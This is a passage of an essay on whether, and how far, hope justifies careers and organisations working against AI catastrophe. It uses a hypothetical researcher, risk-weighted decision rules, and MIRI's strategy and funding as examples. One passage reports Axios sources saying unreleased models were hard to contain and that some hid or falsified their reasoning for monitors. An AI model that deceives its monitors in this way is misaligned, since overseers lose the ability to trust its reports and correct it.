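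Commenters on the post pointed out that a card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all of humanity's outs, so someone who plays to the outs she can think of may ruin others. One warned that if an out is that the next few turns go better than expected, nearly any desperate play is worse than ordinary good play. Another imagined a hundred people playing to their outs with no shared leadership, often working against each other. Ladish replied that he didn't know of any outs at the time and was working on things that an out might need. He thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to make good plans, and said that one leading alignment researcher had lost motivation from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail.

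I think the commenters are right about the danger, and Ladish's reply partly addresses it. Searching for outs, and doing work that many outs would need, preserves the ones we don't know about, while a drastic step that makes sense only if there is no other way to win damages them. Writers still link to the post in 2026. An FAQ from August of that year discusses whether work on human reproductive genetics could help before artificial general intelligence arrives. Anyone who works on something so slow is planning for the futures in which AI comes late, which can be reasonable as long as they know they are doing it.

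### Assuming a convenient fact

Yudkowsky mainly worried about a mistake people can make when there are strong arguments that their clever scheme for saving the world won't work. They reason that if the arguments are right, everyone dies anyway, so they may as well act as if the arguments are wrong.

This is partly sound. If nothing Ines does matters in the futures where humanity is doomed, she should choose what to do by its effects in the others. Rioux's *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2022) connects hope with a greater willingness to take risks. But it is a mistake to treat the futures in which *her scheme* works as the only ones in which humanity can survive. If she plans only for the futures in which companies use her software, and talks them out of other safety measures because hers is the one that has to work, she may do harm in the 900 where humanity could survive without her software.

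Yudkowsky added that people rarely stop at one assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they reason that they are doomed if it is true, so they might as well assume it isn't. Few people keep count, but three independent assumptions with a 20% chance each have less than a 1% chance of all being true. He also thought that such schemes often do damage, because their inventors dismiss every objection with the same reply. In his view, if anyone saves the world, it will be people who kept facing how bad things were and were ready when something unexpectedly went right.

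Ladish agreed, but he distinguished comfortable assumptions from things that have to go right on any path to survival. If a good outcome needs both a way to detect deception and a government willing to act on the findings, someone can reasonably work on detection while thinking that the government will probably do nothing. Her work is necessary for success and will be available if the government does act, so she doesn't have to assume that it will.

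The same holds for planning around a treaty. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 20% chance that governments will agree to pause the most advanced AI training. She can prepare by spending one day a week on tools for checking compliance, since they take time to build. A colleague gives the treaty the same 20% but drops his work on oversight because, he says, only a treaty can save us now. His credence is as good as hers, so he hasn't broken any theoretical norm. But he fails Martin's practical test, because he has nothing to offer in the 80% of cases where no treaty comes, and catastrophe might have been averted in some of them.

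## Judging a career built on the hope

Ines's team could now become a ten-year programme, and its director wants her to join for all ten years. She gives the programme a 5% chance of producing something that AI companies use. A hospital where she once worked has offered her a permanent job in its computing department, with a good pension.

Suppose Ines scores each way the decade could go by how well it serves all her ends together, including her wish to help humanity survive. She gives 100 to ten years in a programme that succeeds, 0 to ten years in one that fails, and 15 to ten years at the hospital. The 100 covers only her part in the success, since her colleagues would have done most of the work and somebody else could have filled her place.

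The programme's expected value is 5% of 100, which is 5, so the hospital job is three times as good. The programme would need a 15% chance of success to match it. At a 5% chance, plain expected value would favour the programme only if success were worth more than 300. With these scores, she needs an argument other than expected value for joining.

### Giving more weight to the best case

Rioux explains hope using the philosopher Lara Buchak's rule for choosing between gambles, which lets people differ in how they treat risk. Under this rule, a gamble's value is the value of its worst outcome plus the improvement from each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. In an expected value calculation, the weight is the chance itself. Buchak instead gives each person a function, r(p), that turns the chance p into a weight.

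If Ines's function is the square root of p, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 0.224. The programme is then worth

0 + √0.05 × (100 − 0) ≈ 22.4

which beats 15. A cautious person might square the chance instead, so that 5% gets a weight of only 0.0025.

| Weight given to a chance p | Value of the programme at 5% | Chance at which it equals the hospital job |
|---|---|---|
| p (plain expected value) | 5 | 15% |
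| √p (bold) | 22.4 | 2.25% |
| p² (cautious) | 0.25 | 38.7% |

People who use these three rules can agree that the chance is 5% and that success is worth 100. They disagree only about how much a good result should count when it is unlikely.

Rioux gives the example of two aspiring novelists, Gabriel and Jules. Each has spent two years writing full time, and the same six publishers have rejected both. They want success equally and agree that it is unlikely. Jules looks for other work, while Gabriel keeps sending out revised versions of his manuscript. Rioux thinks both may be rational, which is impossible under plain expected value if they share all their beliefs and desires. She says people weigh two competing concerns when they choose an action, whether it might go very well and whether it is very likely to go fairly well. A hopeful person focuses on how good the goal is rather than on the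 odds, so she gives more weight to the chance of its going very well.

The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun rejected this picture of hope because she thought that someone focused on the outcome she hoped for would miss signs that she should stop. Rioux replies that a person can dwell less on the odds and still notice when they change, though she admits that this balance is hard to keep.

She also thinks that giving up is often better when the chance is very low, even for a bold person, so hope is "not a panacea". The square-root rule gives the same result. At a tenth of the present chance, 0.5%, the programme would be worth about 7, and Ines should go to the hospital. Someone who would join at any chance above zero is using a different rule, maximax, which ranks gambles only by their best outcome. Buchak rejects maximax because nearly every option has some chance of leading to something great,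 so a person who follows it cannot choose between them. Ines should therefore be able to name a chance low enough that she would refuse.

Ines should also be careful about where she applies the rule, because the square root inflates small chances far more than large ones. It multiplies a 5% chance by about four and a half, but a 1 in 10,000 chance by a hundred. If she applied it to a 1 in 10,000 chance of personally making the difference between catastrophe and survival, she would be treating that chance as 1%.

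### Whether the permission is only a taste for risk

A sceptic could say that the licensing stance is nothing special. Ines says a 5% chance of success permits her to build a career on the hope, but perhaps she just likes long shots.

This has some merit. An attitude to risk, like the licensing stance, can differ between people who share the same beliefs and desires. Rioux even agrees with Martin that practical norms govern this part of hope, so a bold weighting is unreasonable when it wrecks the person's other projects. Buchak's rule also gives a number, whereas Martin's account leaves Ines to judge for herself how much a 5% chance permits.

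But Bess also takes the licensing stance, even though she has no gamble left to choose. Rioux says that hopes like hers, for things outside a person's influence, can help someone cope but don't seem able to change how they weigh risks. So the permission must cover Bess's daydreams and good moods as well as gambles.

A general taste for risk would also show up in the rest of Ines's life. If she used the square-root rule for everything, she would pay only about half the fair premium to insure her flat against a 1% chance of total loss. Buchak assumed that each person has one attitude to risk for all decisions. Rioux disagrees, because someone can be cautious about returning to a sport after an injury but bold about a career. If Ines insures everything she owns and is bold only about averting catastrophe, her hope probably explains the boldness.

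In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) make a similar point about perseverance. Buchak's theory can describe people who persevere as tolerant of risk, but it doesn't explain what makes them tolerant, and people who dislike risk can be very persistent.

Ines could test herself by imagining a different gamble with the same scores and the same 5% chance of success, such as starting a restaurant. If she would take that too, she has a taste for risk. If not, either her hope is influencing her choice or she has scored the programme's success too low.

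The permission is therefore more than a new name for a taste for risk. But when Ines chooses between two jobs, the hope and the bold weighting are the same consideration, so once she has used the square root to get from 5 to 22.4, she can't count her hope as a further reason.

### Holding to the aim as bad news comes in

Suppose Ines joins the programme. In the first year, an important experiment fails and a company that seemed interested stops returning calls. She has to decide how many setbacks like these should change her mind.

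Morton and Paul start by arguing that if people dropped a goal whenever something else had a higher expected value, they would rarely finish anything hard without a lot of luck, because most long projects go through periods when they look doomed. But someone who refuses to reconsider, or won't look at the evidence, can't tell when she has become foolishly stubborn.

Their answer concerns what they call a person's evidential threshold, which is how strong new evidence must be before she revises her belief about her chances. A student choosing a subject can reasonably rule out English after one disastrous essay, because she has other good options. Once she has committed to physics, one bad exam shouldn't convince her that she can't do it. Commitment raises her threshold, which protects her from giving up during a temporary dip in confidence.

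She still responds to the exam, though, by changing how she studies and keeping track of further results. If enough of them are bad, she cuts her estimate sharply. Morton and Paul can call this rational because they think the evidence about a distant goal often leaves room for more than one reasonable belief. A person's practical needs may then influence which threshold she uses, but only among those already acceptable as ways of finding out the truth.

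The threshold also doesn't justify pursuing a goal that nobody should have adopted. Morton and Paul imagine an adult who has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes, has always failed, and resolves to become a world-class runner. Her past results already show that she has little chance of succeeding, and her resolution doesn't change that evidence.

Ines should therefore settle on her 5% estimate before she signs, using the standards she would apply to a stranger's project. After that, she needn't lower it to 4% because of one failed experiment, provided that she redesigns the experiment and records the failure. An outsider might reasonably lower their estimate to 4% after the same failure.

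*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that Morton and Paul leave it unclear how a person's thinking before she commits fits with her thinking afterwards. On their view, bad news that might rightly stop Ines from signing shouldn't make her leave if it comes the day after she signs. This is reasonable if signing has changed her situation, for instance because she has turned down the hospital and her colleagues are counting on her. If nothing has changed except that she has made up her mind, it does look arbitrary.

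The account has a more serious limit for Ines. It doesn't allow people to resist compelling evidence that success is highly unlikely, and she already accepts that success is highly unlikely. Morton and Paul think a person can sincerely commit herself despite low expectations, as long as she believes success is possible. But a raised threshold can only keep her estimate at 5%. She still needs something like Rioux's account of hope to show that 5% was enough to justify joining.

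Morton and Paul are doubtful about that. They think hope is easiest to justify when people have no good alternatives, as in serious illness or an unjust prison sentence. If someone has other good options and strong evidence that her project won't work, they expect hope to do harm. They compare someone who accepts that she will probably become a celebrated novelist, while believing the chance is very low, to someone who treats a ladder as sound while believing that it isn't. They object that such a person keeps "two sets of books", one for what she believes and another for what she acts on.

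Their complaint about the books applies to Pettit's hoper, who acts as if success were likely, but not to Martin's, who acts on a single estimate. Their point about alternatives is harder to answer, because Bess had exhausted the standard treatments, whereas Ines has a job offer from a hospital.

### What the ten years have to fit with

Ines's score of 22.4 depends on her own attitude to risk, but her husband would share the losses. If he weights chances cautiously, the programme is worth 0.25 to him, and her hope doesn't entitle her to gamble on his behalf. It seems fair for her to be as bold as she likes with things that only she would lose, such as her chance of becoming head of the hospital department. For the rent, or the care of anyone who depends on them both, the more cautious of the two should decide. They could agree on a sum that they will never use for the programme.

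How much money she starts with also matters. Morton and Paul describe a low-income student who perseveres with a class instead of dropping it. If he fails, he could lose his funding and have to leave college, whereas a richer student would only be embarrassed. They conclude that people with little to spare may do better to stay highly sensitive to bad news even after committing themselves. The same ten-year plan could therefore be sensible for a colleague with family money and reckless for Ines. Morton and Paul find their conclusion distressing, and blame unjust circumstances rather than the people in them.

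Perseverance can also damage people's health. Morton and Paul cite research, begun by the epidemiologist Sherman James, on people who are strongly committed to hard work while facing financial insecurity, unstable families and discrimination. These people tend to have worse health, including high blood pressure and heart disease, than either advantaged people who persevere or people who don't persevere. This doesn't show that a stressful job in AI research would do the same. But someone who plans to live on short grants for a decade should take the risk seriously, partly because a breakdown in year three would also end her contribution to the programme.

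Ines should also check that she wants the ten years of work as well as the outcome she hopes for. *The Intersection of Hopes and Dreams*, a philosophical paper on when people should follow their dreams, describes a student whose idea of a legal career comes from television. He imagines giving brilliant speeches to a judge but knows nothing of the long hours and painstaking attention to detail. Most of Ines's decade would go on bug reports, grant applications and meetings with company lawyers. It would also be a bad sign if she had wanted this for only a month, since a brief enthusiasm shouldn't determine ten years of anyone's life.

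Ines should also compare the programme with the best alternative use of her years, which may not be the hospital. Suppose a regulator is hiring people to work on a rule that would require AI companies to report accidents. Ines gives this work a 40% chance of success and scores success at 45 and failure at 0. By plain expected value, the job is worth 18, more than either the hospital or the programme. By the square-root rule it is worth about 28.5, so even a bold person should prefer it to the programme. It also serves the same hope for humanity's survival. If she still wants the programme, she should ask whether she is more attached to her team's software than to its purpose.

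If two options are equally good, a person's hope can decide between them. *The Intersection of Hopes and Dreams* describes an activist choosing between two causes that are equally important and equally feasible. One moves her more, and that seems a good enough reason to choose it.

Finally, it matters whether she can undo the choice. Morton and Paul repeat a story that the psychologist Claude Steele tells about organic chemistry at Princeton, a course that can decide whether a student gets into medical school. Advisers suggested that struggling students drop the course and retake it later or elsewhere. Most white and Asian students readily agreed. Black students more often stayed past the last date for dropping it, and many ended up with low grades that endangered their chances. Steele thinks the pressure of a negative stereotype can push people into such counterproductive effort. Until the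 deadline, these students still had another route to medical school.

Being able to return to the hospital could greatly raise the expected value of Ines joining the programme. Suppose she will know after three years whether the programme is promising. There is a 20% chance that it is, in which case it has a 25% chance of success, and otherwise it has none. Her overall chance of success is still 5%. If the hospital will take her back after three years, the remaining seven years there are worth 10.5. Joining then has an expected value of 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 10.5, which is 13.4 instead of 5. That is close to the value of staying in the hospital job, even if she isn't bold about risk. She should ask the hospital whether it would take her back before she works on her attitude to the odds.

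### Foundations other than hope

Ines could have a reason like Alan's, which is that her work will help other people even if the main hope fails. A failed programme might still publish methods that other teams use, train people who go on to better projects, or show that an approach is a dead end. If these benefits raised the score for failure from 0 to 11, the programme's plain expected value would be about 15.5. She could then take the job without hoping for the main success.

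The parallel is imperfect, because Alan can be confident that there will be future patients, while Ines herself puts the chance that humanity suffers a catastrophe at 90%. A benefit that takes thirty years will therefore probably reach nobody, or reach people who have already lost most of what she wanted to protect. Alan's reason applies to her mainly if the benefits come early, so she should find out whether the team publishes as it goes or only at the end.

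She might also feel a duty to work on the problem whatever the odds. The philosopher Mara van der Lugt defends a similar view in *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025), mostly with climate change in mind. She distinguishes pessimism, a dark view of the future, from fatalism, the belief that nobody can change it. In her view, pessimists can strive for a better world without expecting anything from their efforts except the knowledge that they did their duty.

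Van der Lugt takes her names for two kinds of hope from a pair of paintings by George Frederic Watts, both called *Hope*, the earlier one greenish and the later one blue. Green hope is some confidence that things will turn out well. Blue hope comes from a sense of justice or duty. Her formula for it, quoted in Rochelle's *Espérer à l'ère de la crise climatique* (2025), is "It had to be done". Her strongest example is the Jewish uprising in the Warsaw ghetto in 1943. The fighters had almost no chance of winning, but she thinks their revolt was justified "for reasons of justice, dignity, and solidarity, if not victory".

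She also makes a practical claim, which New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness* reports with approval. Activists who depend on good news are "quick to burn up, quick to burn out", whereas pessimists don't need successes to keep going and are more honest about what is working. That may be true, but a few admirable examples can't establish how large numbers of people behave.

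Blue hope differs from hope as Martin describes it because it doesn't require asking whether the chance is good enough. *Hope Without God?*, in First Things, argues that this makes it incoherent. If activists believe it is too late to do anything useful about the climate, their hope is irrational and their work is futile. If they don't believe it, their hope has a chance and is no longer pessimistic. But this leaves out people like Ines, who thinks success is possible but very unlikely. She is a pessimist by any ordinary standard, and her work could still succeed.

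Rochelle has a better objection to the idea that pessimism is a virtue. Expecting the worst because the evidence points that way is just good reasoning, while expecting it whatever the evidence gives up the clear sight that van der Lugt values. So Ines should try to get the 5% right rather than try to be a pessimist or an optimist.

Blue hope is most helpful to someone who has already decided what to do and needs a reason to carry on. It is much less helpful for choosing a job. The fighters in Warsaw had no safe alternative, because the Nazis were going to deport and murder them anyway. Ines has several alternatives, and a duty to help avert catastrophe doesn't determine which she should take. She could fulfil it at the regulator, or perhaps by working at the hospital and giving away part of her salary. To choose, she has to ask how much good each would do, which again depends on the probabilities.

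Van der Lugt's argument may also fit AI catastrophe less well than climate change. She says people will still have reason to act after the climate passes points of no return, because they can still prevent some of the suffering. If AI kills everyone, there will be nothing left to prevent. Her point applies better to a future in which humanity survives with little control over its own affairs, and to smaller harms along the way.

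### People in AI safety who expect to fail

People who expect failure may be in the minority even among those who work on the problem. An older survey, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, included 19 technical safety and strategy researchers at organisations such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Of these, 11 saw more than a 10% chance that the field would fail to solve technical safety problems and that this would cause a permanent and drastic loss. The person reporting the figures had predicted that over 80% would say so. Even those 11 may still expect success, since someone who puts the chance of failure at 15% thinks success is more likely.

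Some have become gloomier since. *Have we already lost?*, published on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, gives reasons for this pessimism. One concerns the policies in which AI companies promise to limit what they do with dangerous models. Many never mention withdrawing a model already in use, and Anthropic, which pioneered such policies, has loosened its own.

*I have hope*, from late 2025, replies to a post in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the bleak situation and wrote "I believe that we will win". The author is grateful for the sentiment but doesn't share the belief, and takes hope to mean thinking that a win is possible and that it is worth working to make it more likely. This is close to Martin's account, but it omits her question of whether the chance is good enough for the work.

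In *A modest case for hope*, the members of an AI safety study group face the question "What if it's all for naught?" The author answers by describing how it feels to walk into the room each week and see how able and committed the others are. Good colleagues are an excellent reason to enjoy a job, and able people joining the field may improve the odds slightly. But a room full of enthusiasts would probably feel the same if the odds were ten times worse.

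Others do without hope. *Fighting without hope*, an older post, says that people can lose faith in their plan and stay in the fight, and asks how they find the motivation. One commenter points to tragic heroes who remain brave while losing to an overwhelming enemy, and thinks people should be ready to go down fighting even if that seems utterly irrational. This is a stirring way to face an unavoidable defeat, but a poor way to choose between a software programme and a regulator, since a person can be equally brave in either.

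*Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* is the most relevant to a ten-year path. Its author is committed to a strategy that will take three to six years, with some benefits along the way. Critics who think everything will be over in three years call this a failure to take the problem seriously. The author suspects that some of them cling to the three-year figure because they are afraid they would stop fighting if they let the reality sink in. Ines still needs her own view of how much time there is. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, an older survey, found that alignment researchers generally didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years. If she now thinks it will arrive sooner than that, most of a ten-year programme would come too late to help, and the 5% would have to come from what the team can finish in its first few years.

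These writers are not a random sample of the people who think catastrophe is likely, because someone who came to the same conclusion and took the hospital job has little reason to post about it on a forum for people who stayed.

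## Judging an organisation built on the hope

The director who wants Ines for ten years also has to ask whether a 5% chance is enough, but he is deciding for more people than himself. His programme employs twenty people, and its donors could have given their money to a hospital. Martin's test compares a person's hopeful activities with their own scheme of ends, but the programme has a mission, a budget, and staff and funders who want different things and disagree about the odds.

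Martin wrote about people, so applying her analysis to an organisation is a stretch. An organisation can't be drawn to an outcome or look forward to it, so it can't hope in her fullest sense. But a board can adopt an estimate of the chance of success and resolve that the chance is good enough to spend money on. If the licensing stance is a judgement rather than a way of seeing, a board can take that stance by voting.

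A charter that says only that the programme exists "to make AI safe" sets an aim but leaves out which commitments the odds of success justify. The board could record that it sees a 5% chance of AI companies adopting the software. It could add that it thinks this chance justifies spending $10 million and asking staff to commit for three years at a time, but not borrowing money or asking anyone to work unpaid.

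A mission also gives a board much less to test a plan against than a scheme of ends gives a person. Bess's wish to provide for her family rules out the mortgage, but an organisation with a single purpose has no second aim that could rule out a plan. Nearly any plan that slightly raises the chance of success will promote the mission, so a board that looked only at the mission could approve one that exhausted the staff and spent all the money. The restraint has to come from the aims of the people who supply the work and the money.

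### Who can give permission

People can consent to risking what is theirs. Ines can stake her own years, and a donor can stake her gift. The board can decide how to use the gifts, but only for the purpose the donors had in mind. If donors gave money for software and the director wants to spend it on television advertisements, he needs to ask them again.

An organisation's staff and donors don't all have to agree about the odds of success. Suppose the director says 5%, one engineer says 1% and a donor says 12%. The engineer may work there because she likes the problem and the salary, in which case she doesn't need hope. But if the donor wouldn't give at 5%, and the director knows she believes the odds are 12%, he should tell her his own estimate before he accepts her donation.

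Boldness is also harder to defend with other people's money. Ines could prefer the programme to the hospital by weighting its 5% chance at 0.224, but a foundation that backs a hundred such programmes can't reason that way. If they succeed or fail independently, it will get about five successes worth 100 each, or 500 in total. A hundred grants that each reliably produced 15 would total 1,500. The programmes would need fifteen successes to match that, which has less than a one in a thousand chance of happening.

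### How MIRI changed its plan

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best real case, because its leaders think humanity will probably fail and have run the organisation on that basis for years. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He soon decided the assumption was false, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe. The original plan failed on theoretical grounds, because it would have worked against what he hoped for, however good its odds of success.

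In 2017 MIRI began a large, engineering-heavy push in alignment research, and at the end of 2020 Soares reported that it had largely failed. MIRI's leaders spent about two years looking for a better approach and changed strategy in 2023. In early 2024 Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, explained that MIRI would probably put policy and communications ahead of research. Its goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better.

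MIRI's leaders had become less confident that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than those leaders had expected. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader had opened by asking the guests for their P(doom). Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but he chose it because every other plan he knew of looked worse.

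In Martin's terms, MIRI no longer had permission to rely on alignment research as its main plan, but it kept its hope for humanity's survival. Bourgon made this change easier by describing MIRI as a group of people who care about humanity's future, share some loose intuitions, and should drop any strategy that turns out to be wrong. Blöser and Stahl could call the care for humanity's future fundamental and the research programme replaceable.

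Being the best of several poor plans is a reason for MIRI's staff to choose this one if they are going to work on survival at all, but it doesn't show that the plan deserves money from a donor who might otherwise buy malaria nets. One person at MIRI also disputed the ranking in the announcement itself, arguing that research was the institute's real strength over the longer term. A commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement of its case, said that the argument relies heavily on AI improving very fast. If researchers had three years to work with near-human systems before those became superintelligent, the commenter thought, it would be much harder to say whether AI would take over. In that case technical research might deserve its former priority.

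The budget followed the new plan. In its appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) estimated that it would spend about $7.1 million that year and about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach, $2.3 million on research and $2.6 million on operations. Most of the research is governance work, such as drafting a treaty and working out how inspectors could monitor AI chips, though MIRI still supports a small amount of technical alignment research.

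The appeal called the default outcome lethal but "not hopeless", and gave no probability. MIRI's leaders have been more specific elsewhere. A New York Times profile, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), begins with Yudkowsky telling the reporter that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) reports that he also told his interviewer "I don't think it's inevitable". The two men's estimates are compatible, since Soares's covers only the next decade. But a donor needs a different number, the chance that MIRI's campaign produces a treaty that the world would otherwise have gone without.

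Soares has paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years, which comes close to relying on the catastrophe. MIRI is more careful with its money and tries to keep two years of spending in reserve. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the appeal raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it asked for. Then Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, which roughly tripled the reserves. A reserve of a few years makes sense on either man's odds, because it keeps people at work while a treaty is still possible.

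The appeal also tested whether donors accepted the new plan. It was MIRI's first in six years, and the leaders didn't know whether people who had paid for research would pay for a campaign. About 350 donors gave, and the 155 who had given before supplied 62% of the money. That is decent evidence that earlier donors accept the change, though it leaves out those who stopped giving.

Since then MIRI's staff have started a daily news channel, presented six governance papers and called in a newspaper for the US government to lead a global halt, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). MIRI's 2024 communications strategy also made a smaller request, that governments and AI companies build an "off-switch", meaning the ability to stop AI development later if they choose. This probably has better odds than a treaty, which would need an off-switch anyway. The request also has some support in the AI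 industry. MIRI quotes a June 2026 post in which Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop the most advanced AI development.

### Organisations with better odds

Geoffrey Irving is a co-founder and the chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation. In Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, he says that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years and that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence on whether they will still work once AI surpasses human level. Someone with his estimate can reasonably put technical research first.

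Irving and MIRI's leaders seem to want the same thing, but unlike Alan and Bess, they seem to disagree about how likely the technical route is to work. Martin's practical test can't settle that disagreement.

Others have given odds that donors could use. "Plan A" is a proposal for countries to slow AI development together, with each regulating its own companies and checking on the others. Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and that one of them sees a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Multiplying the chance of adoption by the 85% chance of then avoiding catastrophe gives a 4–17% chance that the plan is adopted and catastrophe is avoided. MIRI could publish its own estimates of the same two probabilities for its treaty.

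AI companies claim better odds than any of these. Amodei's estimate, for example, leaves a 75–90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But a company that builds powerful AI relies on success in a way that MIRI does not. Donors lose some money if MIRI's campaign fails, whereas people who never heard of a company's safety plan may die if it fails, and neither the board nor the staff can consent on their behalf. AI executives often reply that a less careful competitor would build the same thing. If that is true, the company adds less harm, but it still doesn't have the consent of the people it puts at risk.

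Some people inside these companies now doubt the odds too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe they can be released safely. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

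Some sources think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also debated keeping future models for internal use only. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this costs it money. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. In these replies, neither spokesperson said what test result would make their company stop.

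Two dozen sources can't show how many employees share these fears, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Still, MIRI's recent updates mention that more than a thousand employees, as well as AI chief executives, have called for a possible slowdown, so the worry isn't confined to a few people.

An employee who has changed her mind first needs to work out whether her job raises or lowers the chance of a good outcome. A researcher who tests models for deception may still be raising it. A colleague who makes the models more capable may not be, and her permission to do that work came from an estimate she has since given up. She won't have a better plan just because she leaves, however. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned in September that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained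 that he hadn't explained what anyone should do about it. That criticism is a little harsh, given that MIRI's leaders needed more than two years to replace a plan they had stopped believing in.

### Taking advantage of hope

Martin's article *Hope and Exploitation* (2008) argues that a researcher or drug company in a medical trial can take unfair advantage of a patient's hope without telling her anything false. Hope can make people deliberate worse by their own standards. According to a blog post on research ethics, *Keeping Alive with Hope* (2008), one of the observations Martin starts from is that hope often colours how a person interprets and uses information.

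A recruiter can exploit the way hope affects what information people attend to. Suppose a doctor tells Bess that tumours shrank in two of forty patients. To fill his trial, he only has to dwell on the two and mention the other thirty-eight as he leaves. He could also hold the meeting on the afternoon she learns that her last treatment has failed. Bess always asks about side effects, but reading a transcript a month later, she might notice that she never asked this time.

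Someone hiring for an AI safety organisation can do much the same. He offers a candidate a one-year contract at 40% below her current salary, and talks about how few people work on the problem and how little time is left. This may all be true, but a candidate who badly wants humanity to survive may be so absorbed in the cause that she forgets to ask what happens when the year ends. A fair recruiter would bring this up himself and give her a week to think.

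Who gains also matters. When a charity pays its staff less, the savings go towards work the staff want done, which makes the bargain less unfair than a drug company's. An AI company is closer to the drug company if it recruits people through their hope of making AI safe and its shareholders profit from what those recruits build, although such companies usually pay very well.

Deadlines can put similar pressure on donors. MIRI's appeal offered to match the first $1.6 million given by December 31, and donors gave nearly $1.3 million of their $1.8 million total on or after Christmas Day. The appeal looks fair, because MIRI would have received the matching grant only if donors matched it, and many Americans give at the end of the year for tax reasons. It would have been unfair if the funder had planned to pay regardless.

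### What recruits and donors should hear

When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets, an employee replied that MIRI wanted to be free to try many odd things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one. He said donors could expect "lots of stuff that doesn't pan out and the occasional home run", and that those who wanted to buy a specific, known product should send MIRI less money.

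Donors therefore know what kind of bet they are making, which is more than many charities offer. The commenter still wanted to know which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. The employee, speaking for himself, counted the book and the early theoretical research as successes. He called the research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. He also said that MIRI's staff seem to be about right when they estimate a project's chance of working.

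If so, they could publish those forecasts once each project is over, next to what happened. They would lose little flexibility, and donors could check the claim. MIRI has already published a similar poll. In 2023 it asked most of its researchers when artificial general intelligence would arrive and reported a median of nine years, with one outlier at 52. It could just as easily poll them on whether the campaign will produce a treaty.

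Recruits are owed the same information, and they need to know what will happen to them if the project fails. The director of Ines's programme could put this in the offer letter:

> We think there is about a 5% chance that AI companies will use our software. We have money for three years. If no company has agreed to test the software by then, we will publish everything, pay each of you four months' salary and close. Other teams could still use our test cases. We think that would help them a little, but not enough to prevent a catastrophe.

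Some good candidates will read the letter and go elsewhere, which is partly why the director sends it. Writing it once may not be enough, since seeing a doctor barely changed what the Sutton patients expected. He could ask each candidate to say in her own words what she thinks will probably happen. If she says the software will probably save the world, he should go through the letter with her again.

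### Dividing the budget

The promise about the test cases means little unless someone pays for them. Suppose the director has $10 million left after setting aside the money for closing. He can spend it on getting AI companies to adopt the software, or on work that would be useful even if they never do, such as publishing test cases and training newcomers. He scores adoption at 100 and estimates the rest as follows. The bold column uses the square-root rule, as Ines did.

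| Spent on adoption | Spent on other work | Chance of adoption | Score if companies don't adopt it | Plain expected value | Bold value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $0 | 5.0% | 0 | 5.0 | 22.4 |
| $8m | $2m | 4.7% | 4 | 8.5 | 24.8 |
| $6m | $4m | 4.1% | 6 | 9.9 | 25.0 |
| $4m | $6m | 3.2% | 7 | 10.0 | 23.6 |
| $2m | $8m | 2.0% | 7.5 | 9.4 | 20.6 |

A director who goes by plain expected value should spend $4 million on adoption, though $6 million is almost as good. A bold director should spend $6 million. Neither should spend all $10 million on it, because the last $2 million buys only 0.3 percentage points of extra chance, whereas the first $2 million of other work is worth 4 points if companies ignore the software, which is likely. These figures are invented, but the last few people hired onto a project often add the least.

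On plain expected value, he would have to score adoption above about 1,270 to justify putting everything into it. Humanity's survival is worth far more than any such number, but it is also what makes the test cases worth publishing, so if he raises adoption's score for that reason, he has to raise the test cases' score too.

When the other work becomes useful matters more than its exact share. On Ines's numbers, humanity survives in only 900 of the 9,500 futures in which companies don't adopt the software. If the test cases became useful only after the danger had passed, their score would fall from 4 to about 0.4, and moving $2 million to them would raise the plain expected value from 5 to only 5.1. The director should therefore spend that money on something other teams can use this year.

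## How the hope goes wrong, and when to give it up

Suppose Ines reads the director's letter, gets the hospital to promise to take her back, and joins the programme. Her hope was justified on the day she signed, but it could stop being justified through changes too gradual for her to notice unless she knows what to look for.

### When imagining success replaces the work

Martin thinks people overrate hope, partly because hoping so easily turns into fantasising. Milona reports Martin's example of a high school student who hopes to get into a particular college. The student pictures herself in lectures and living in the dorms, and also getting good grades and writing a strong application. Picturing college life can remind her why she wants it, and picturing the application may give her an idea for it. But she may also enjoy imagining college life so much that she never starts the application.

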